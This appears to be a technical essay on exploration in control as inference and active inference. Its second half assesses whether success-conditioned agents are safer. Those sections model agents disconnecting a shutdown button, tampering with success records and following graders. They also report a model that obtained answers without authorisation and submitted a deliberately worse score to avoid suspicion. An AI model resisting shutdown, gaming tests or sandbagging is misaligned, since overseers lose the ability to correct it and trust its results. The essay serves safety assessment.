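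Under control as inference, the unknown action has a weight of $e^0 = 1$, while each of the others has a weight of about $e^{\beta}$. The agent picks the unknown action 3.9% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 0.08% of the time at $\beta = 5$, so it takes an average of 25 rounds to try it at $\beta = 1$ and about 1,300 at $\beta = 5$. Raising the reward scale to make the policy more decisive therefore also makes the agent learn more slowly.

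O'Donoghue and colleagues compare methods by their regret, the total reward lost relative to an agent that knew the environment from the start. The best possible policy has an average regret of 1.5, and Thompson sampling has an average regret of 2. In each round, Thompson sampling draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were real. It therefore tries the unknown action half the time until it learns which environment it is in. The regret of control as inference grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

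Their fix, K-learning, weights each action by $\mathbb{E}[\exp(\beta Q)]$, averaging over the environments the agent considers possible. At $\beta = 1$, the unknown action's weight is $(e^2+e^{-2})/2 \approx 3.8$, compared with 2.7 for the sure payment. The agent now tries the unknown action 13% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 89% at $\beta = 5$. With a well-chosen $\beta$, the agent's average regret is at most 2.2.

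The same kind of average made the exact posterior favor gambles, but that average was over chance events, whose outcomes the agent can't repeat at will. An agent that discovers an action that always gives a reward of 2 can repeat it until the game ends. (With one round left, the unknown action is another gamble, with an average reward of 0.) For longer tasks, K-learning adds a bonus of $\sigma^2\beta/2n$ to an action's expected reward, where $\sigma$ is a constant and $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action, so the optimism fades with experience.

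O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the methods on a grid where the agent receives a small penalty for each move right but can reach the only reward only by moving right at every step. Control as inference needed exponentially more attempts as the grid grew, while K-learning and Thompson sampling still performed well on large grids. They acknowledge that control as inference often performs very well when exploration is not the main difficulty.

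### Explore consistently

An agent can have correct beliefs about each individual action and still explore badly. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) describes a corridor where the reward at the end is either always 1 or always −1, with equal probability. Each move forward carries a tiny penalty, and the agent can leave at any point without one.

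At every point in the corridor, moving forward has a 50% chance of being the best action. If the corridor is 20 moves long, an agent that moves forward with that probability at each step reaches the end about once in a million attempts. It usually moves forward a few times and then leaves, which is not the best plan in either environment. This is similar to the incoherence in the card game, where the random players usually wasted a diamond opening.

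Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore ask how likely an action is to be best, given that every earlier action was also best. Once the agent has moved forward, only the environment with the good reward fits that condition, so the agent continues to the end. It takes two attempts on average to get there. Thompson sampling has the same average because it keeps one sampled environment for the whole attempt.

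This gives "success" a precise meaning in an unknown environment: the best policy would reach this state and take this action. The exponential of the reward was only a convenient substitute. The exact posterior probability of this event is usually too hard to compute, so the team's algorithm, VAPOR, approximates it. VAPOR chooses how often to visit each state and action, $\lambda(s,a)$, by maximizing

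$$\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)] + \sigma(s,a)\sqrt{-2\log\lambda(s,a)}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma(s,a)$ measures the agent's uncertainty about the average reward, so the bonus disappears where the agent has nothing left to learn about it. VAPOR considers only visit frequencies that some policy could produce under the expected transitions, so the agent can't plan on transitions more favorable than it expects. Under standard assumptions about the agent's prior beliefs, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version needed about half as much play to reach the peak performance of a similar agent without the bonus.

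### Active inference and expected free energy

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, associated mainly with Karl Friston. It describes an agent with a model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. The agent perceives by adjusting its beliefs about those states to minimize variational free energy, which is the negative of the evidence lower bound that Levine used to correct control as inference. When choosing how to act, it favours plans with low expected free energy.

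The agent's goals are a preferred distribution over observations, $C(o)$, with no separate reward. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, describe the agent as inferring which actions it most probably took, given that it achieved its goals. Success conditioning is based on the same inference, but expected free energy also gives the agent a reason to seek information.

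Write $q$ for the agent's predictions, $s$ for the hidden state, $o$ for the observation and $u$ for a plan. In one common form, the expected free energy of a plan is

$$G(u) = -\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid u)}\big[\log C(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid u)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s \mid o,u)\,\|\,q(s \mid u)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. The second subtracts the expected information gain, which is how far the observations should move the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. The other common form is

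$$G(u) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o \mid u)\,\|\,C(o)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid u)}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(o \mid s))\big]$$

It adds the divergence of predicted from preferred observations, called risk, to the average randomness of observations once the state is known, called ambiguity.

Bayes' rule connects the two. It implies that $q(s \mid o,u)/q(s \mid u) = p(o \mid s)/q(o \mid u)$. Taking logarithms and averaging turns the information gain into

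$$\mathcal{H}\big(q(o \mid u)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid u)}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(o \mid s))\big]$$

Substituting this into the first form leaves the ambiguity as a separate term. The entropy of the observations combines with $-\mathbb{E}[\log C(o)]$ to give the risk. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) also proves that the two forms are equal.

The equality requires exact Bayesian beliefs, which most agents can only approximate. Planning several steps ahead adds another approximation. Wei (2024) explains in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that the usual method predicts the state at each future step separately and adds up the scores, which ignores how the steps depend on each other.

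Some versions put the preferences on hidden states instead of observations, which can change the objective. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) looked for a single definition that would yield four published formulas. They found one, but it has no known justification, and it restricts what an agent can prefer to observe. For example, if a sensor reports which of two states is true with 90% accuracy, no distribution over the states produces good readings more than 90% of the time, so the agent can't prefer to see only good readings. Another definition has a justification but yields only two of the formulas.

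### When it differs from expected utility

Suppose a designer turns a reward into preferences by setting $C(o) \propto \exp(\beta R(o))$. Then

$$G(u) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R] - \text{information gain} + \text{constant}$$

If every plan has the same information gain, minimizing $G$ is equivalent to maximizing expected reward, where the reward is the logarithm of the preferred distribution.

If the agent can see the state directly, there is no ambiguity, and the information gain equals the entropy of the outcome. Finding out how a coin landed then counts as information, even if the agent has no use for it. This can make the agent prefer a worse plan. Suppose the preferred distribution is 90% good and 10% bad, and the agent has two plans:

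| Plan | Expected log-preference | Outcome entropy | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 90% of the time | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Always good | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |

An agent that treats log-preferences as utilities chooses the plan that is always good, but one that minimizes expected free energy chooses the other plan because its outcomes match the preferred distribution exactly.

A defender of active inference can reply that the agent got the mixture it preferred, 90% good outcomes and 10% bad. That reply is fair if the designer wanted a mixture, as someone might want a varied diet. But a designer who wrote 90% to mean "good is much better than bad" has specified the wrong goal. The agent would choose the plan that is always good only if the preference for good outcomes exceeded about 96%.

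With $n$ possible observations, the information gain can't exceed $\log n$, so a single choice gives up at most $(\log n)/\beta$ of expected reward. In the bet between a sure −5 and a one-in-ten chance of 0 with −20 otherwise, at $\beta = 1$ the expected free energy $G$ is 17.7 for the risky action and 5 for the safe one, apart from a shared constant. An agent that chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{-G}$ takes the risky one about three times in a million. It avoids the exact posterior's mistake because it predicts outcomes with the true transition probabilities.

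### When active inference maximizes reward

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves that the difference disappears as $\beta$ goes to infinity. In that limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward among fixed sequences. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward and the agent can see the state, it picks the one with the most varied future states. The proof assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and infers hidden states exactly.

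Choosing the best fixed sequence of actions differs from choosing the best policy. The standard method chooses a first action by summing $e^{-G}$ over every plan that begins with it, including plans the agent would never carry out. In the three-card game, suppose the agent's preferences assign winning a probability of 0.9 and only the final result matters. Of the four plans that open with a diamond, one always wins and three always lose, for a total of $0.9 + 3 \times 0.1 = 1.2$. The four plans that open with a heart each win half the time, for a total of 2.4. So the agent opens with a heart, even though playing three diamonds would always win.

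A stronger preference for winning, above about 98%, would correct this choice, but it can't help when the best later action depends on chance. Suppose one option wins 75% of the time, while another puts the agent in one of two rooms at random, each with a different winning button. An agent that sees the room before choosing a button always wins, but any sequence of actions fixed in advance wins only half the time. The standard method therefore takes the 75% option, however strong the preference for winning.

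Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard method is optimal only for one-step plans. Sophisticated inference, a recursive version, assumes that the agent will minimize expected free energy again at each later state. In the limit, it maximizes expected reward over any finite number of steps. In the card game, it opens with a diamond even at a 90% preference, because the best continuation after a diamond has an expected free energy of 0.105, compared with 0.51 after a heart.

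These theorems show that active inference can reproduce reward maximization if a designer makes the preferences extreme enough. They don't cover the moderate preferences in the table. Da Costa and colleagues don't consider every departure from reward maximization a flaw in a theory of behaviour, since people also explore and keep their options open.

### What information is worth

Wei explains why a planner that uses fixed action sequences might need an information bonus. If it can't change its later actions in response to an observation, it assigns no value to making one. The Bayes-optimal policy accounts for all its future observations, so it needs no bonus. It already counts the value of information, which is the extra reward that better-informed choices will bring.

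Suppose an agent must say which of two boxes holds a prize. Its reward is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and it gets no feedback. It can give up some reward to look inside a box first. Looking raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1, so it is worth up to 0.5. The information gain is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which counts as $0.69/\beta$ units of reward.

| Planner | Most it would pay at $\beta = 1$ | Most it would pay at $\beta = 10$ |
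|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed sequences, no bonus | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed sequences with information gain | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Sophisticated inference | 1.19 | 0.57 |

With fixed sequences, the bonus makes up for leaving out the value of information, but it gives the right value only when $\beta$ is about 1.4. Sophisticated inference already counts the value of information, so adding the bonus makes it overvalue information. At $\beta = 1$, it would give up 1.19 in reward to find a prize worth 1. Looking at a hidden coin unrelated to the prize would earn the same bonus, even though that information is worthless.

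The size of the bonus also doesn't depend on how often the agent can use what it learns. In the problem with ten actions, trying the unknown action also gains 0.69. An agent that scores one round at a time at $\beta = 1$ compares this with 1 for the sure payment and never tries the unknown action, however many rounds remain. Active inference therefore gives an agent a reason to explore but doesn't always meet O'Donoghue and colleagues' objection.

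Wei proves upper bounds on how much reward a planner loses relative to the Bayes-optimal policy, and the information bonus lowers the bound. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the bonus removes a ninth of the part of the bound that depends on information. The theorem assumes that the new policy's choices are, by one measure, no worse than those of a planner without the bonus. It also assumes that observations add more value through reward than they remove by leaving less to learn, and that every observation gains at least 2 nats of information. That is enough to single out one of about seven equally likely possibilities, while looking in a box gains only 0.69 nats.

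Wei calls these assumptions conservative. Even where they hold, lowering the upper bound on the loss doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. The theorem supports the idea that information gain can partly replace the missing value of information when observations are very informative, but not the idea that it values information correctly.

### Where the information term comes from

Supporters sometimes present expected free energy as the natural extension of variational free energy into the future. Millidge and colleagues dispute this. Variational free energy uses the agent's beliefs after an observation, so its average over future observations is

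$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(s \mid o,u) - \log C(o,s)\big]$$

where $C(o,s)$ is the agent's model with its goals built in. Expected free energy has $q(s \mid u)$, the belief before the observation, in place of $q(s \mid o,u)$. The difference between the two quantities is exactly the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the natural extension discourages exploration, and that the drive to explore comes from the replacement.

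How strongly the natural extension discourages exploration depends on where the goal enters the model. If $C(o,s) = C(o)\,q(s \mid o,u)$, the beliefs about states cancel, leaving $-\mathbb{E}[\log C(o)]$, which is ordinary expected utility. If the goal instead changes the probability of an observation given the state, so that $C(o,s) = C(o \mid s)\,q(s \mid u)$, a penalty for information gain remains.

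In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) trace the main difference between the two frameworks to how each represents the agent's goal. Control as inference keeps an unbiased model of the world and adds success variables, so the goal enters as a likelihood. Active inference builds the goal into the model itself by making preferred observations more probable. They conclude that control as inference makes an agent explore only at random, by rewarding varied actions, while active inference directs it towards informative observations.

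They also show that active inference in fully observed tasks is equivalent to KL control, the approach used in Todorov's biased coin example. In that example, the best choice left a 27% chance of heads because the agent was penalized for changing the odds. An active inference agent with matching preferences would make the same choice, even if it could make tails certain without penalty.

The critics of the standard derivation instead propose the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the predicted and preferred distributions over states and observations together. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) splits this objective into a term for preferred observations and an information gain about both hidden states and unknown parameters of the environment. The new objective has a clearer starting point, but it ranks the two plans in the 90% example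 the same way. With $C(o,s) = C(o)\,q(s \mid o,u)$, it reduces to the risk term, which is again 0 for the plan that is good 90% of the time and 0.105 for the plan that is always good.

In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) explains many exploration methods by distinguishing "evidence" objectives from "divergence" objectives. Maximizing the expected log-preference is an evidence objective and favours the plan that is always good, while matching the preferred distribution is a divergence objective and favours the 90% plan. Wei mentions another derivation of expected free energy, from information geometry, which assumes that future actions and observations have matching entropy. Whether real environments satisfy this assumption is still open.

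### Planning as variational inference

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, recover expected free energy by changing the model instead of the objective. Besides a factor for preferred states, they add three "epistemic priors". These favour plans that lead to varied states, states that produce predictable observations, and observations that reveal the environment's parameters. The variational free energy of the enlarged model is then

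$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(u)}[G(u)] + \text{complexity} + \text{constant}$$

The complexity term measures how far the agent's beliefs about plans and their results depart from the original model.

The epistemic priors depend on beliefs that the agent is still computing, and the team chose their form to produce the terms of $G$. The proof shows that variational inference can carry out this kind of planning, but not that Bayes' rule requires an agent to seek information. In tests that included a T-shaped maze with a cue to the reward's location, the epistemic priors were enough to make agents seek information. Policies also did better than fixed plans when transitions were random, as Da Costa and colleagues' analysis would suggest.

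An agent that minimizes $F$ can still be optimistic about chance. The formula for $F$ holds for any beliefs about future states, and the complexity term adds only a finite penalty for beliefs that differ from the true transition probabilities. In the bet, an agent that starts with even odds and adjusts these beliefs to minimize $F$ gambles 94% of the time, as it did under the exact posterior. To avoid this optimism, the agent again has to hold the true probabilities fixed.

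## Judge whether a success-conditioned system is safer or more reckless

Conditioning on success can make an agent count on luck and take risks that a careful planner would refuse. But one round of conditioning often changes the agent's behavior very little, and an agent that mostly repeats what people already do is unlikely to invent a new kind of harm. Whether the system is safer or more reckless depends mainly on how often the prior policy takes the dangerous action and how much that action raises the chance of success.

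### The shutdown game

*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* uses an Atari game to argue for safety. (A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off.) The player tries to get a high score. A supervisor has a button that stops the player and sets the score to zero, and presses it in 1% of games. The player can disconnect the button at any time.

An agent that maximizes expected score will disconnect its shutdown button immediately if doing so has no downside. Shutdown is also a hard problem for agents with other preferences. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

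A success-conditioned policy chooses differently because it imitates the successful players. If few players in the data disconnected the button, few of the winners did either, so the policy will rarely do it. It can still learn to play well, because good moves are common among the winners.

Suppose players disconnect the off-switch in 1% of runs, and disconnecting has no effect except to prevent a shutdown. If shutdowns ruin 10% of the other runs, each round of conditioning multiplies the odds of disconnecting by $1/0.9$. The table shows how the result changes with the share of runs ruined.

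| Runs that shutdown would ruin | Disconnects after one round | Rounds until even odds | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | about 457 | disconnects at once |
| 10% | 1.1% | about 44 | disconnects at once |
| 50% | 2.0% | about 7 | disconnects at once |
| 99% | 50% | 1 | disconnects at once |

The argument for safety works well in the top two rows. In the bottom row, resistance becomes common after a single round because about half the players who succeeded had disconnected the switch. The agent therefore has little reason to resist an off-switch that people rarely use, but a strong reason to resist one that would prevent almost every success.

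### How far one round can go

Bayes' rule puts a general limit on the change. If success has probability $p$ under the prior policy, then for any behaviour $B$,

$$P(B \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid B)\,P(B)}{p} \le \frac{P(B)}{p}$$

because $P(O \mid B)$ can't exceed 1. Conditioning on an event that happens one time in ten makes any behaviour at most ten times as common among the selected runs. The same limit applies to average harm, if harm is never negative. The assessor doesn't need to know in advance what the harmful behaviour looks like, which is the bound's main attraction.

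For example, if ordinary operation causes a disaster in one run in a million, at most one in 10,000 of the best 1% of runs contains a disaster. A maximizer has no such limit, because it will choose a one-in-a-million behaviour every time if that behaviour scores even slightly better than the rest.

However, the bound describes successful runs in the data, and a new policy can behave differently when chance events intervene. *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* says its argument will probably fail if the supervisor needs two successive actions to shut the player down, and a calculation shows that it can fail badly.

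Suppose the supervisor starts a shutdown in 1% of games, and the player then has one chance to disconnect the button, which players in the data take 1% of the time. A game fails only if the shutdown goes through. Disconnections then occur in one game in 10,000, and they are about as rare among the successful games. But once a shutdown has started, only players who disconnect succeed. The conditioned policy therefore disconnects every time a shutdown starts, which makes disconnections 100 times as common, even though $1/p$ for the whole game is only 1.01.

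An agent like this would leave the switch alone in ordinary play and resist every real attempt to use it, though a trained network might, by luck, see too few such games to learn to resist. For a valid limit, the assessor must use the probability of success from the state where the agent chooses. Here that probability is 1% once the shutdown has begun, so the limit is 100.

Small probabilities can also accumulate over a long run. If a network's errors give the agent a 0.1% chance of disconnecting the button at each of 1,000 steps, it will do so in 63% of runs. One remedy suggested in the discussion of the shutdown game is to lower the sampling temperature, which makes likely actions likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Squaring the action probabilities and rescaling them would cut the share of runs with a disconnection to about 0.1%. But this would also suppress rare good actions. In the earlier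 example, where conditioning raised the probability of a much better action from 0.1% to 0.9%, squaring would cut it to about 0.008%.

### Satisficers, quantilizers and exponential weights

The size of $p$ depends on how the user defines success. A satisficer accepts any result that reaches a fixed standard. If past players often reached it, $p$ is large and conditioning changes the policy little. Once the policy meets the standard every time, further rounds of conditioning don't change it.

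A quantilizer chooses at random from the best fraction of what the prior policy would do, such as the top 10%. In that case, it makes any behaviour at most ten times as likely as it was under the prior policy, however high the top scores are. This guarantee is useful to someone who doesn't trust the score. But if a developer retrains the policy on its own top 10% each round, the score needed to reach the top 10% keeps rising and the limits multiply, so after three rounds a behaviour can be up to 1,000 times as likely as it was under the original policy.

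Exponential weighting is closer to maximization, because a high enough reward can outweigh any prior. At $\beta = 1$, returning 20 more than the alternatives multiplies a behaviour's odds by about 485 million. If the behaviour's probability was one in a million before, the policy now chooses it more than 99% of the time. If safety depends on unlikely actions staying unlikely, the top-fraction rule with a fixed prior is the safest of the three for an unfamiliar score, and the exponential rule is the least safe.

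### Old habits can be dangerous

Staying close to the prior is protective only if the prior is safe. We have good reason to expect a prior learned from human demonstrations to be safe, because people usually avoid breaking things, lying and hurting bystanders even when the score doesn't penalize it. A policy trained on their behaviour inherits that restraint.

A success-conditioned system also copies the bad habits of the players it learns from. In one case from the discussion of the shutdown game, 99% of players begin by slapping a button that has a 1% chance of destroying them. The survivors win as often as the players who left the button alone. Almost all winners slapped the button, so the conditioned policy slaps it too, while a policy that maximizes expected return would not.

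The yes-or-no label adds another problem, because every failure counts the same. Suppose a maintenance crew inspects the machine on half its jobs and skips the inspection on the other half. When it inspects, it finishes on time in 80% of jobs and late in the rest. When it skips the inspection, it finishes on time in 95% of jobs and causes an explosion in the other 5%. Conditioning on finishing on time raises the share of skipped inspections from 50% to 54%.

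A designer can include explosions in the return by assigning 1 for finishing on time, 0 for lateness and −100 for an explosion. A maximizer then always inspects. Conditioning under the faithful label makes inspection more likely, but the policy still skips 49% of inspections. On the new scale, inspecting has a success rate of 99.8% and skipping has 95%, so Bayes' rule shifts the policy only slightly. The tendency to stay close to the original behavior, which kept the off-switch connected, also preserves a habit that causes explosions.

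Conditioning on rare high returns makes a system more reckless because it selects risks that happened to succeed. In the bet of 1 against 10, asking for 10 selected only the gamble. Similarly, asking for the fastest deliveries on record will select drivers who sped and happened not to crash, and the examples will leave out the crashes.

### Ask for something nobody has done

A commenter on the shutdown game raises a harder case, in which the user asks for a score higher than any in the data. A model that understands how shutdown works may infer that it must disconnect the button to get such a score. Someone replied that the prior still affects what the model does, so an unlikely action can stay unlikely even if the model knows that it helps.

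Both points follow from Bayes' rule, and the numbers decide between them. Suppose players disconnect the button once in a million runs. A run with the button disconnected reaches the requested score one time in 100, and any other run reaches it one time in a billion. Then the odds of disconnecting, given that score, are

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 10^{-2}}{10^{-9}} = 10$$

so the policy disconnects 91% of the time. The prior did count, since the odds would otherwise have been ten million to one, but it wasn't enough. The general bound gives no protection here, because $1/p$ is about 90 million.

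If the result has never occurred, the data can't supply these probabilities, so the network has to extrapolate them. Extrapolating well isn't necessarily safer. A network that has learned only the surface pattern of high-scoring games may play its usual game, while one that has learned how the game works may find the extreme means of achieving the result.

Asking a language model for extraordinary work can also change whom it imitates. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to a document's author being an AI system with unknown aims. If such a system produces work of the requested quality one time in 1,000 and a human author does so one time in a million, work of that quality is about equally likely to come from either. A user who wanted excellent human work would then get an imitation of the AI system about half the time. Specifying a human author or an early date could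 help if the model treats the label as reliable, but the added condition also makes the combined event rarer, which weakens the general bound further.

### Success on paper

Assessors usually observe a record of success, such as a passed test, and an agent can sometimes change the record without doing the work. Suppose an agent tampers in 0.1% of runs, tampering always registers as success, and honest runs on a hard task succeed 5% of the time. Each round of refitting then multiplies the odds of tampering by 20. Tampering rises to 2% of runs after one round, 29% after two and 89% after three. By then the recorded success rate is 89%, and the true one has fallen from 5% to 0.6%, assuming honest runs haven't improved.

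If honest runs succeed 90% of the time, tampering takes about 66 rounds to reach even odds. The danger is greatest on tasks the agent can rarely do properly, where developers may be most eager to see progress. A maximizer with the same measure of success would tamper at once if it knew how, while conditioning also moves the agent toward tampering, but more slowly.

Language models do find such loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* introduces four games with flaws that models could exploit, including chances to tamper with rewards and evaluate themselves. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. It also describes a Claude Mythos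 model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. Checking only the highest scores would miss that kind of cheating.

### What spreads over many rounds

Refitting converges to an optimal policy under the right conditions, and in the shutdown game the optimal policy disconnects the button, so the protection is temporary. One commenter suggests that by the time repeated filtering has produced a competent player, that player will probably have learned to disconnect the button too.

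This need not happen, because skills and dangerous habits can spread at different speeds. Suppose a good technique and disconnecting both start at 1%, and the technique doubles the chance of success. The technique passes 99% after 14 rounds. If shutdown would ruin 10% of runs, disconnecting has risen only to 4.2% by then, so a developer who stops there gets most of the skill and little of the resistance to shutdown. If shutdown would ruin half the runs, the two spread equally fast.

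Slow early growth can also mislead an observer, because later rounds can add much more. If shutdown ruins 10% of runs, one more round raises the disconnection rate by 0.1 percentage points when the agent disconnects 1% of the time, but by 2.6 points when it disconnects half the time. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls dynamics that depend on the starting point in this way "rich-get-richer".

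A developer can slow the spread by mixing in human demonstrations. Suppose each new policy learns half from the original demonstrations and half from the last policy's successes. If shutdown would ruin 10% of runs, disconnecting settles at 1.1% of runs, however many rounds follow. If shutdown would ruin 50%, it settles at about 7%, and if shutdown would ruin 99%, it settles at about half. Mixing therefore works when disconnecting helps only a little. It also lowers performance somewhat, because the human demonstrations preserve ordinary mistakes.

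Douglas and colleagues suggest going further and keeping an agent's faults on purpose. A developer could choose training data that leave a capable agent mistaken about what it can control or which long plans it could carry out. Incoherence discourages plans that need many good moves in a row, but it discourages useful plans as much as harmful ones, and refitting removes it, as it did in the ten-round card game. Delusions are a worse safeguard, because an agent that wrongly expects success may act when it should stop.

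### Traits that come along with success

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for how training changes any trait of a model's outputs, whether or not the reward depends on it. Let $s$ measure the trait in an output, and let $\omega$ be the output's new probability divided by its old one. The change in the average trait is

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

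Evolutionary biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes between generations. Under exact conditioning, $\omega$ is an output's success rate divided by the overall success rate. A trait therefore spreads if it is more common in outputs that succeed, even if it doesn't cause the success, but conditioning can't introduce a trait that no output already has.

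Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the training run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers measured how strongly a wrong suggestion swayed the model, and the formula's estimates closely followed the measured changes over 100 updates.

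The formula is an accounting identity, so the experiment mainly shows that developers can estimate it from samples. That is still useful because they can monitor a trait they worry about while the reward measures something else. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers another quantitative framework, intended to identify the training pressures that make misaligned traits more common.

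### Reward-seeking in trained models

One such trait is reward-seeking, in which a model does what it predicts its grader will reward, even against the wishes of its users or developers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to a well-intentioned one, so filtering on success keeps the outputs of both.

To test whether a model was following the grader or trying to please OpenAI's leaders, Højmark and colleagues changed what two copies of the model believed by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, the two preferences were swapped. If both copies follow the grader, a wish to please the leaders can't explain their behaviour.

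They applied this to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
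| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, models also increasingly followed the grader on style, such as the choice of quotation marks, while contrasts between other authorities changed much less. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

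This is good evidence that training on success can make a model more sensitive to how its graders judge success. The contrast between beliefs is the strongest part of the design, because a general decline in honesty would have raised both numbers for the late checkpoint, but one fell. The result is weaker evidence about success conditioning in particular, because the o3 run used reinforcement learning. With a yes-or-no reward, the first step of reinforcement learning points in the same average direction as training on successes, but later steps can differ. The invented documents may also have favoured one authority in ways the team didn't notice.

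In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on checkable rewards, and did not find it. This was one person's course project, but it directly tested a second model, and the result is evidence that such training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

The variety of training tasks could explain some of the difference between models. In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning dominates after training if the tasks are varied enough, however rare it was at the start. This is probably because thinking about the grader helps on every task, while a habit suited to one task is reinforced only on that task. Real models may have other traits that are just as widely useful. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers several motivations that training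 might favour in this way and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

None of these experiments tested whether a model resists shutdown. But they weaken the claim that a system stays safe because it began as an imitator, since o3's later checkpoints responded to the grader in ways the early one mostly didn't.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can't settle the matter by asking whether a system "maximizes" or "imitates". These questions get closer to the risk.

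1. **What exactly counts as success, and what records it?** Look for ways to obtain the record without the result, and check some middling scores as well as the best ones. Ask whether the label separates a harmless failure from a disaster. If it doesn't, conditioning won't either.

2. **How often does the prior policy do the dangerous thing, and in which situations?** If 3,000 runs contain no example, the rate is probably below 0.1%. Conditioning on a one-in-100 success could still raise that to 10%. Average rates aren't enough, so start some tests at the moment when a shutdown has begun or a task is about to fail.

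3. **How rare is the requested success from each of those situations?** Divide the dangerous behaviour's rate by the probability of success to get the worst case after one round. If the result exceeds 1, or if nobody has ever achieved the requested outcome, the bound offers no protection. Raise the target in steps in a contained environment and watch for sudden changes in method.

4. **Which outcomes depend on chance?** Run the new policy under the true odds and count the accidents there, because successful records leave many of them out. Ask whether the agent chose its actions for their average results or for their best ones.

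5. **How many rounds of training on success have there been, and did the standard rise between them?** Rare behaviour is hard to track directly. Distinguishing a rate of 0.10% from 0.13% takes about 100,000 runs at each point. It is usually cheaper to force the behaviour in a sandbox a few hundred times and compare the success rate with and without it. The ratio of those two rates shows roughly how fast the odds will grow each round.

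6. **Does the agent behave the same way when it doesn't expect a test?** OpenAI reports that awareness of being in an evaluation has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. An off-switch test should therefore look like ordinary work, and the assessor should repeat it after every further round of training.
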